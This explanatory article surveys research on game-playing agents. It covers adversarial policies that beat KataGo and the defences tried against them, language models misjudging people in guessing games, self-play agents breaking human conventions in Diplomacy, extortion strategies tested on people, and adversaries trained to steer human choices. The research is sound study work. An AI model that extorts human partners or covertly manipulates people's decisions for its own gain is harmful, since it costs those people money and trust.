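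Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July with careful, conventional play, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). But he started each game with a two-stone advantage because he believed that people could not beat it in an even game. KataGo played unusually in the game he lost. Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* as saying that its second move may have lost it about a point but made a month of his preparation useless.

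### Three defences and their new attackers

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. For the second defence, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table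 shows how often these attackers won; the defended program won the other games.

| Defence | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the final round | – | 59% | 42% |
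| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. Capturing the two stones saves one of the adversary's doomed groups.

After nine rounds of defensive training, a KataGo network lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had already faced, but new variations of the ring still beat it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle. The training also weakened the network's ordinary play, and the undefended network it started from beat it in 66 percent of games.

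Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also vulnerable to the attack, which is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks cause the weakness. They suspect self-play training instead. But their transformer was much weaker than KataGo, reaching top human level only with 32,768 visits, and they don't rule out that a larger one would resist the attack.

Some evidence suggests that combining convolutional and transformer layers helps a network resist the cyclic attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested such a network on 24 games from the original attack, and its measure of the attack's chance of success fell from 70 to 24 percent. But a known attack is easier to resist than a new one. KataGo's ring training also stopped the original adversary, but new adversaries later succeeded.

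KataGo now has a transformer network. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the network makes fewer misreadings in complicated fights. This claim is about ordinary analysis, and finding out whether the ring weakness remains would require training an attacker against the new network.

### What the attacker depended on

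The attackers trained against a version of KataGo that didn't change, so it made the same mistake game after game. A person who had lost a ring would probably watch for the next one. KataGo's developers adapted it from one version to the next, and each time the attackers had to train again. At 4,096 visits, the best attackers won 47 percent of games against the May 2023 version, 65 percent against the December 2023 version and 75 percent against the May 2024 version. The attackers were trained differently, so these figures don't establish a trend, but they also don't show that another year of practice on ring positions made KataGo harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, as a defence.

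Finding the weakness also took a lot of practice. The passing adversary trained on about 92,000 games. The cyclic one needed about a million games and 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. An agent that meets an opponent only a few times can't learn this way unless it has a copy to practise on. Using a known weakness is much easier, as Pelrine's wins show. Finding one may become easier too. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a given agent plays badly and doesn't require training an opponent.

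Go is zero-sum, so it doesn't matter how badly the adversary plays as long as KataGo loses. In a non-zero-sum game, such as one where both players need to coordinate, an agent that confuses its counterpart may lose too.

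## What happens to an agent that ignores how people usually play?

An agent can also lose when nobody is trying to exploit it, because it wrongly predicts how people will play. The standard example is a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. In equilibrium everyone picks 0, because at any higher average the target is below the average and somebody could do better by guessing lower.

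When players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, a player who expects random guesses, which average 50, picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, the next step is 15, and the steps continue toward 0. People most often stop after one or two steps, according to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025).

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, review earlier experiments with people. In the economist Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, students' guesses averaged 36.73. Only 6 percent guessed below 10, and nobody chose 0.

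Suppose an agent joins 17 such students, whose average is m. Its own guess g shifts the group average slightly, so it hits the target exactly when

g = (2/3) · (17m + g)/18, which gives g = 17m/26.

In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, the best guess is 24 when the other players average 36.73. An equilibrium player who guesses 0 lowers the target to 23 and loses to anyone who picked a number from 1 to 46. The prize is the same whoever wins, so guessing 0 doesn't change the total payoff, but it gives the equilibrium player's chance of winning to the others.

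Ignoring typical play hurts an agent less as the other players gain practice. When Nagel's students played further rounds and saw the earlier results, their guesses moved toward 0, so a guess of 24 would soon have been too high. With only two players, typical play doesn't matter, because the lower number is always closer to two-thirds of the average and a guess of 0 can't lose.

### How language models guess

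In a study in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, Alekseenko and colleagues also gave the game to five language models from 2024. They copied 16 set-ups from experiments with people and collected 50 answers per model in each. The prompt described the opponents, but none actually played. Four models guessed lower on average than people had. The fifth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, guessed about as high as people or higher.

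These are the average guesses in the three 18-player games where the target was two-thirds of the average. The formula above gives the best guess.

| Opponents | People's average | Best guess | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects | 36.7 | 24.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 41.8 |
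| Game theory conference audience | 19.0 | 12.4 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 37.8 |

HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says that the models often play "too smart" and lose. The study reports no wins or losses, and its averages only partly support the claim. Guessing lower than people do makes sense in this game because the best guess is below their average. Against the first group, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude guessed too low but still came closer to the best guess than the average student. Against the economics students, all three guessed too high. The results support the claim best against the conference audience, where all four models guessed too low and only Claude came clearly closer to the best guess than the average attendee.

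Some of these guesses may reflect the role the prompt gave the models rather than a prediction about people. The prompt told each model that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents. Claude's guesses averaged 42 against people with low scores on a test of reflective thinking and 7 against people with high scores. In one answer, it explained that, as someone with a low score, it tended to go with its first instinct. The models also failed to find the safe move in the two-player game, where their averages ranged from 10 to 46. Their low guesses in larger groups are therefore weak evidence that they had worked out the theory.

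*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against recorded guesses from people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each won 17 percent of sessions, the most of any model. Claude Opus 5 won 16 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 10 percent and GPT-5.4 8 percent. A player's chance of winning depends on the size of the group, so these rates allow comparisons between the models but don't show whether any of them beats the average person. Knowing economics wasn't enough to win. GPT-5.4 answered 95.6 percent of a set of economics olympiad questions correctly and GPT-4.1 only 78.4 percent, but GPT-4.1 won about twice as many sessions.

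Developers who lack data on people might let an agent practise against language models instead, but models vary less than people do. Across the benchmark's prediction tasks, the general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues examined most closely reproduced only 53 to 70 percent of the spread in people's answers. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that small models each cluster on one or two guesses in the two-thirds game. Making their output more random widened the cluster but didn't reproduce the human mix of shallow and deep reasoners. People also guess lower against language models than against other people, according to a review of 15 studies in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026).

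Models can misjudge people in other competitive games too. In Colonel Blotto, players divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. A good allocation depends on how others tend to divide their troops. In the tournaments described in *Not Yet* (2026), people outperformed language models. Many of the models' allocations resembled simple templates, while people more often used better-calibrated rules of thumb.

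### When everyone follows a convention

In the guessing game, an agent gains by reasoning about one step further than most people, but in games that depend on a convention, it has to do exactly what they do. A convention, such as driving on the right, is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and people follow it because others do.

Suppose two players who meet must each choose A or B. If both choose A, each earns 1. If both choose B, each earns 1.2, and if they differ, both earn nothing. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing B. Nine people in ten play A. An agent that meets people at random can expect the following:

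| Agent's choice | Agent | Counterpart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, like most people | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The agent that plays B earns 0.78 less per meeting than it would with typical play, and the people it meets lose the same amount. B is the better convention, but the agent can't establish it alone. Playing B earns more than playing A only if q, the share of others who play B, is above 5/11, because only then does 1.2q exceed 1 − q.

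This problem is easy to miss in self-play, because two copies that train together and settle on B earn 1.2 each in every round, which looks better than anything people achieve with A. The loss appears only when a copy plays with people. If such agents made up more than about 39 percent of the population, though, B would become the better choice for everyone, and people who kept playing A would lose out.

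### DORA and the seven-player game

The board game Diplomacy is a much larger test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. On each turn, all players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal their orders together. A unit can hold its position, move, carry another unit across water, or support a neighbouring unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended place needs more support than the defence has. A support order works only if it matches what the other unit does. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer from each other's moves who is cooperating and how.

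If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule divides the victory according to the squares of the players' supply centres:

player i's score = Cᵢ² / Σⱼ Cⱼ²,

where Cᵢ is the number of centres that player i controls. The scores always add up to 1, which makes the game constant-sum. For strategic purposes this is the same as zero-sum. Some of the players can still gain together at the others' expense. Suppose three players remain, with 12, 11 and 11 centres. If the two smaller players cooperate and each take two centres from the leader, their combined score rises from 0.63 to 0.84 and the leader's falls from 0.37 to 0.16.

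Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, built DORA, a program that learned by self-play without any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a turn, so DORA can't examine them all. One neural network proposes plausible combinations for every player, and another estimates how well each player will do from a given position. DORA treats the current turn as a small game, in which the players choose among the proposed combinations and the estimates serve as payoffs. It computes an approximate equilibrium of this small game and plays it. It then updates its estimate V of the position s by

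V(s) ← (1 − α)·V(s) + α·[r + γ·Σₐ σ(a)·V(f(s, a))],

where a is a set of orders for all players, σ(a) is its probability in the equilibrium, f(s, a) is the position it leads to and r is any score received. The constants α and γ set how quickly the estimate changes and how much later scores count. DORA also trains the first network to propose the combinations that the equilibrium uses.

A randomly initialised network might never propose some of the best combinations. DORA therefore takes good ones, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units and adds the variation that does best against the current equilibrium. Most completely random combinations are useless, so small changes to good ones produce improvements far more often.

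In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand. Its average score, adjusted to reduce the effect of luck, was 78 percent of the available total. Like the Go programs, it was superhuman but still exploitable. An opponent trained specifically to beat it won 90.5 percent of the time.

In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. SearchBot, one of the strongest earlier programs, plans ahead with networks trained on human games. DipNet is a weaker program that imitates people. The seven players' shares always total 100 percent, so an equal share is 14.3 percent, and the average for the other six can be calculated from the single agent's share.

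| Lone agent | Six others | Lone agent's score | Average score of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 14.8% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% | 16.5% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% | 12.9% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% | 8.4% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% | 15.4% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% | 16.1% |

SearchBot does very badly among DORAs, but a lone DORA also scores below an equal share among SearchBots. Against six DipNets, DORA scores above an equal share but gains less than half as much as SearchBot does. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA had learned to play well within an equilibrium very different from the one people play.

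The last two rows are the best evidence for this explanation. The two DORAs learned by the same method and differed only in their random starting point, so they probably had similar skill, yet each did badly when surrounded by copies of the other. For example, if a population always attacks with one unit and supports with its neighbour, a newcomer that expects the opposite arrangement will fail to help or get help, even though both arrangements work. The same thing happens to someone who plays B among people who play A, except that in Diplomacy the other players gain what the misfit loses.

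### Staying close to human play

Starting self-play from networks trained on human games helps, but an agent can still drift away from human conventions as it trains. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore penalise the agent for departing from human play throughout its training. If h(a) is the probability that people choose action a and Q(a) is the action's expected payoff, the agent looks for probabilities π(a) that maximise

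Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/h(a)).

The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's choices are from people's. It is zero if they match and grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely take. The solution is to choose each action with probability proportional to

h(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).

The agent imitates people when λ is very large and almost always takes the action with the highest payoff when λ is very small. In the second case, how often people choose each action matters only when the payoffs are nearly equal.

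In the A-or-B game, where h(A) is 0.9 and h(B) is 0.1, a strong enough penalty for departing from typical play can return agents to the human convention. Suppose two copies of an agent have settled on B, so that B yields 1.2 and A yields nothing. With λ = 0.5, B's weight is 0.1·exp(2.4), or 1.10, and A's is 0.90, so each copy cuts its use of B to 55 percent. B then yields only 0.66 on average because the partner plays it less, while A yields 0.45, and the next adjustment cuts B to 14 percent. Eventually the copies play A about 98 percent of the time. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is too weak and they keep playing B 97 percent of the time. Returning to A makes the copies compatible with people, but lowers their score with each other from 1.2 to about 1 each.

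The researchers used this method to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. During training, it models players as having different values of λ, where a high λ means sticking closely to common human moves and a low λ means calculating more. It finds an approximate equilibrium among these types, but chooses its own moves with a low λ. Diplodocus can therefore account for people's habits without having to copy their mistakes. On the first turn it uses a higher λ, which makes its openings more varied and more human-like.

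The test was a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. BRBot, another program in the tournament, learned to play an approximate best response to a network that imitates people. The table's last column again follows from the constant total.

| Program | Average score over 50 games (± one standard error) | Average score of the six people |
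|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 12.2% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 12.3% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 12.8% |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 14.5% |

Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. The margins of error are too wide to show that they are better than the best human players, and Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that they are. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is clearer, at about 14 points. DORA's score wasn't clearly below an equal share, so ignoring human conventions mostly meant missing the large gain that Diplodocus made. DORA also faced some beginners, whose mistakes may have partly offset its trouble cooperating.

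The four-point gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could be chance. But in a separate test against a mixed population of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent and BRBot scored 18 percent. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot, a best response to an imitation of human play, relies too much on the imitation's flaws, including blunders that people are less likely to make.

The same test with programs suggests that starting with human data isn't enough. An agent that began with networks trained on human games and then learned by ordinary self-play scored 15 percent, barely more than DORA's 13 percent. It also became worse at predicting what people would do as it trained, while Diplodocus-High stayed good at this as its score improved.

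### How much a game depends on cooperation

Self-play can work in games with more than two players. In six-player poker, programs that learned by self-play became superhuman, even though the theoretical guarantee for equilibrium play covers only two players. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the game as highly adversarial. Poker players have few legitimate ways to help each other, so an agent rarely needs to know the other players' conventions for cooperating.

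The card game Hanabi is at the other extreme. All players share one score, and each can see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints, which may only name a colour or a number. Copies of an agent can learn in training to treat a hint about red cards as "play your oldest card", which conveys much more than the literal hint. A human partner who takes the hint literally plays the wrong card. Programs that learned Hanabi by self-play therefore did poorly with people, as Bakhtin and colleagues note.

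The same problem arises in the video game Overcooked, where players don't give hints. Two cooks share a kitchen and have to divide the work without getting in each other's way. Carroll and colleagues found in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that agents trained by self-play did well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with people. In both games the partner loses as much as the agent because they share a score, whereas DORA's failures in Diplomacy left the total score unchanged and benefited its opponents.

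The evidence that language models follow human conventions is mixed at best, even though they learn from huge amounts of human writing. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* covers a study in which GPT-4 and other models played repeated games. The models did well when self-interest was enough, but worse than people in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players prefer different options but would both rather choose the same one than choose differently. The players can do well by taking turns, but each must give up its favourite in every other round and trust the other to do the same. GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models may handle the game better.

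## Does extortion pay against people?

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who return each other's cooperation earn the same amount. An agent can instead cooperate less often than its partner, but often enough that the partner still earns the most by always cooperating. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that simple strategies can enforce this unequal split whatever the partner does.

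### Four probabilities and a straight line

These strategies look only at the last round. Apart from its opening move, such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating: after both players cooperated, after only the agent did, after only the partner did, and after neither did. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0). A longer memory doesn't help the partner, because for every strategy with a longer memory, one that uses only the last round leads to the same average payoffs against this agent.

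For some choices of the four numbers, the players' average payoffs always fall on a particular straight line. Press and Dyson derived this by showing that the agent can force a determinant, a number computed from a matrix, to be zero. They therefore called these strategies "zero-determinant".

A shorter argument gives the same result. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the expected change in the agent's cooperation is its chance of cooperating next minus its last move. Over a long game these changes average zero, because the agent's cooperation rate can't keep rising or falling. If the agent makes the changes proportional to some combination of the two players' payoffs, that combination must average zero too.

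Suppose the agent wants its surplus, the amount it earns above the payoff for mutual defection, to be three times the partner's. With the earlier payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when only one player defects), the calculation is:

| Last round | Agent's surplus | Partner's surplus | Agent's surplus − 3 × partner's | Change in cooperation (previous column ÷ 13) | Chance of cooperating next |
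|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | −0.308 | 0.692 |
| Only the agent cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1 | 0 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | +0.538 | 0.538 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by 13 keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. The changes average zero, so the column before them also averages zero, which means the agent's average surplus is three times the partner's. The partner can move both payoffs up or down the line but can't move them off it.

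If A and B are the average payoffs of the agent and the partner, and P is the payoff for mutual defection, an extortionate strategy enforces

A − P = χ·(B − P),

where the extortion factor χ is greater than 1. A generous strategy measures from R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and enforces

R − A = χ·(R − B).

A generous agent therefore falls further below R than its partner, unless both earn R. Against either kind of strategy, the partner earns the most by always cooperating.

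An agent can even fix its partner's average payoff at any level from P to R. With the probabilities (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4), the partner averages 2 points per round whatever it does. If the partner always cooperates, the agent cooperates two-thirds of the time, so the partner averages 3 × 2/3 = 2. If the partner always defects, the agent cooperates a quarter of the time, so the partner averages 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. The agent can't fix its own payoff in this way.

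### The payoff if the partner gives in

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested the strategy in the table on people. Each player earned €0.30 if both cooperated and €0.10 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned €0.50 and the other earned nothing.

If the partner always cooperates, only the first and third probabilities matter. The share x of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates then satisfies

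x = 0.692x + 0.538(1 − x), which gives x = 0.636.

The extortioner earns €0.373 per round (0.636 × 0.30 + 0.364 × 0.50), and the partner earns €0.191 (0.636 × 0.30). Compared with steady mutual cooperation, the extortioner gains about 7 cents, the partner loses 11 cents, and their combined earnings fall by nearly 4 cents. But a partner who always defects gets only €0.10, so a partner who cares only about money should accept the extortion.

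A greedier extortioner gives its partner less reason to cooperate. As χ grows, the extortioner's best possible payoff approaches 4.33 points, while the partner's falls toward 1 point, the same as for mutual defection. Two extortioners who both open with defection will defect in every round, which makes it hard for extortion to take over a population.

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of partner. The first adjusts its play toward a higher payoff without considering that the agent might change too. They simulated such a partner against an extortioner with a factor of 5, and the partner ended up cooperating fully in all ten runs, although they didn't prove that this always happens. An agent facing this partner can leave its strategy running unattended. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that learning algorithms can find similar strategies on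 their own when agents are trained against simple learners.

The second kind of partner thinks the agent might back down. For this partner, the situation resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The partner defects, giving up some money in the hope of a better offer. This fails if the agent never changes its strategy, but the agent still loses money while the partner resists.

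### Sixty people against four programs

In the 2014 experiment, each of 60 biology students played 60 rounds against one of four computer strategies. The students knew neither how long the game would last nor that they were playing a computer. The strong strategies had a factor of 3 and the mild ones 1.5. These were the average payoffs per round:

| Computer's strategy | Computer | Person | Total |
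|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | €0.192 | €0.128 | €0.320 |
| Mild extortion | €0.208 | about €0.17 | about €0.38 |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 | about €0.26 | about €0.50 |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 | €0.280 | €0.517 |

The people's payoffs against the strong strategies follow from their average earnings. Their payoffs against the mild strategies are estimates from the straight line, which is nearly exact over 60 rounds. The strong extortioner's expected surplus, for example, is within 1.5 cents per round of three times its partner's.

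Both extortioners outscored their partners, as the theory predicts, but earned less than the generous programs. The computer earned 4.5 cents less per round with strong extortion than with strong generosity, and the person earned about 15 cents less. The strong extortioner earned about half of the €0.373 it would have received from a partner who always cooperated.

People cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds against the extortioners and 67.7 percent against the generous programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortioners rose from 30 to 40 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. A third of the extortioners' partners didn't cooperate at all in the last ten rounds.

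Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal as costly punishment, in which a person gives up money to reduce someone else's. When people cooperated 10 percent less with the strong extortioner, they lost 1.1 cents per round and the extortioner lost 2.9. The ratio of 2.6 is close to what experimenters typically use when they let people pay to fine each other. The strategy also implies roughly this ratio. If the extortioner's surplus is always three times the partner's, every cent the partner gives up costs the extortioner about three.

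People might not have meant to punish anyone, though. Across the experiment, they cooperated 81.1 percent of the time after the computer had cooperated and 22.0 percent of the time after it had defected. Someone who followed these two rates would cooperate in 33 percent of rounds against the strong extortioner and 65 percent against the strong generous program. The extortioner would then earn about €0.207 and the generous program about €0.241, close to what they did earn. A habit of answering in kind could therefore produce most of the difference, even if nobody noticed the extortion. But a constant habit doesn't explain why cooperation with the generous programs kept rising.

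McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, used this rise to argue that fairness matters. They simulated a selfish learner, which changes its strategy only when the change raises its own payoff, and a learner that tries to increase the total payoff while keeping the two payoffs close. Only the second learner, like the human participants, failed to reach full cooperation with the extortioner. In the experiment, people started at about 31 percent cooperation against both the strong generous strategy and the strong extortionate one. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4 percent of the time against generosity and 33.3 percent against extortion, although cooperating more would have raised their earnings equally in both cases. More than half of the participants also said in a questionnaire that equality had affected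 their decisions.

### When people knew they faced a computer

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found a case in which extortion won. They used the same two strong strategies but varied whether the game lasted 60 or 500 rounds and whether people knew their opponent was a computer. This made eight groups of 32 students.

Extortion did better than generosity only when the game was long and people knew about the computer. The payoffs in points per round, with the people's again estimated from the straight line, were:

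| Computer's strategy, 500 rounds, people informed | Computer | Person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 2.94 | 1.65 | 4.59 |
| Strong generosity | 2.26 | 2.75 | 5.02 |

Compared with generosity, extortion raised the computer's payoff by 0.68 points, lowered the person's by 1.11 and lowered the total by 0.43. People cooperated about equally often with both programs (68 and 65 percent), so the extortionate program kept its larger share without losing much cooperation. It still averaged slightly less than the 3 points per round that steady mutual cooperation yields. Its average rose above 3 only in the last 60 rounds, when it reached 3.13.

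When people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate and generous programs earned about the same over 60 rounds. When people didn't know, the generous program earned more, and its lead was larger in the 500-round game. So a longer game alone didn't help the extortionate program. McAvoy and colleagues write that the gap in people's cooperation disappears once they know they are playing a computer, but in the 60-round game, people who knew still cooperated more with the generous program.

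Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and need many rounds to learn how a strategy with random moves responds to them. People who knew they were playing a program were indeed more willing to cooperate after it had defected. But they may also have cooperated because they believed a computer wouldn't back down, making refusal pointless. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the one about fairness, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether a person who stuck to a fixed strategy would get the same response. The results suggest that an AI agent would profit less from extortion if it posed as a person.

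### What makes a partner accept less

A partner's willingness to accept an unequal split also depends on what the partner can see. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) uses a trust game in which only one player can gain by defecting on a cooperator. The other player does best to cooperate whenever the first cooperates more than a quarter of the time. The paper defines "extortion" more broadly than Press and Dyson do, as any strategy that earns more than mutual cooperation against a partner's best response.

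Players got a new partner every round. In one version, the new partner saw only the player's last move. In the other, the partner saw how often the player had cooperated so far. Someone who cooperates three-quarters of the time would look like a defector to about a quarter of their partners in the first version, but fairly reliable in the second.

When people chose their moves round by round, 10 of the 29 potential extortioners in the second version earned more than the 4 points they would get from mutual cooperation. When they committed to a cooperation rate in advance, 17 of the 29 did. None of the 27 in the first version did either way, although many tried. Partners who could see the cooperation rate all tolerated some exploitation, and around a fifth would have cooperated with someone who cooperated only a quarter of the time. So people don't always insist on an equal split, at least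 when they can see how much cooperation they are likely to get.

Power over the partner helps too. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one player played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two partners. In some groups, this player could replace one partner every ten rounds with someone who was waiting and earning nothing. This power raised the player's average payoff per game from 20.7 to 24.3 cents. The partners' average barely changed, from 18.8 to 19.4 cents, so the total rose.

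The researchers classified 13 of the 29 central players with this power as extortioners, compared with 1 of 17 without it. The 13 cooperated in 37 percent of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59 percent. These were the payoffs per game among central players who could replace partners:

| Central player | Central player's payoff | Partner's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not an extortioner | 22.1 cents | 22.1 cents | 44.2 cents |
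| Extortioner | 27.1 cents | 16.1 cents | 43.2 cents |

The 5-cent gain probably overstates what extortion itself earned, because players counted as extortioners only if they cooperated less than their partners did. A player who happened to have unusually cooperative partners was therefore more likely to qualify. But the threat of replacement was real. Partners who cooperated half the time or less lost their place in 51 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for more cooperative ones. Some of those who lost their place regretted their early resistance when it was too late to undo it.

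An outside reward can sustain extortion even when extortion lowers earnings in the game itself. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of people played 49 rounds. In some pairs, one player could win €10 by earning at least 10 percent more than the partner. In others, either player could win the €10 this way. The bonus was larger than the roughly €9 that an average player in these pairs earned from the game.

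Without the €10 bonus, people cooperated 55 percent of the time and earned an average of €0.231 per round each. With the bonus on offer to one or both players, cooperation fell to 35 percent and average earnings to about €0.19, so each pair earned about 8 cents less per round. In 18 pairs, only one player could win the bonus, and 10 of those players did. Players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game than generous players in the pairs without a bonus, and came out ahead only once the bonus was added. Their partners often defected in response, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative.

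An agent that extorts may also lose future partners. Becks and Milinski asked people whether they would play with the same partner again, on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players received an average score of 2.0 from their partners, while extortioners in pairs where only one player could win the bonus received 5.1. People couldn't leave during the game, so its payoffs don't include this loss.

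The evidence on language models is less direct. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, models scored about as well as the best of 240 established strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. They tended to start by cooperating, retaliate against defection and forgive. A player with these habits would probably respond to extortion much as people did, but tournament scores can't confirm this because they combine results against many opponents.

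Short games are also a poor test of extortion. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests models against fixed strategies, and its sample prompt for the prisoner's dilemma includes the game's length, ten rounds. Over ten rounds, the strong extortioner's surplus can differ from three times the partner's by up to 0.9 points per round. Knowing when the game ends gives a model another reason to defect, so its defections wouldn't necessarily be a refusal of extortion.

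### Adversaries trained on human choices

A zero-determinant strategy needs no information about the partner beyond the last round. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, instead built programs that exploit regularities in how people choose. They trained a neural network to predict people's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards, then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this simulated person toward a chosen goal. Without the simulation, the adversary would have needed an enormous number of practice games with real people. They then tested the adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the network tracked each person's choices during play and gave the adversary a summary of them.

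In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, each of which might hide a small reward. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square over the whole task, but its goal was to make people favor one of them. The 157 participants chose that square 70 percent of the time.

The adversary placed the favoured square's rewards where people were likely to find them and the other square's rewards where they were likely to miss them. For example, when the simulated person tried the other square and found nothing, they tended to switch back on the next turn, so the adversary then put a reward behind the square they had just left.

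The adversary depended heavily on having the right model of its target. Another adversary, trained against a standard learning algorithm called Q-learning, got that algorithm to choose the favoured square 73 percent of the time, where an adversary with no influence would get about 50 percent. When the researchers swapped the two adversaries, the one trained on human choices got only 55 percent against Q-learning, and the other got 58 percent against the simulated person.

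In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and not press it when they saw a rare one. This adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and didn't receive people's responses. People made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third task was a ten-round trust game, the closest of the three to extortion. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. If the person invests i units, the round's total payoff is

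(20 − i) + 3i = 20 + 2i.

The repayment only divides this total, so the adversary can increase the total only by persuading people to invest more in later rounds.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' earnings equal. The first adversary repaid generously at the start, especially when someone had invested very little, then cut its repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. The second repaid more, and people increased their investments over the rounds. When someone invested 10 units, which became 30, it returned about a third of the 30, leaving each side with about 20.

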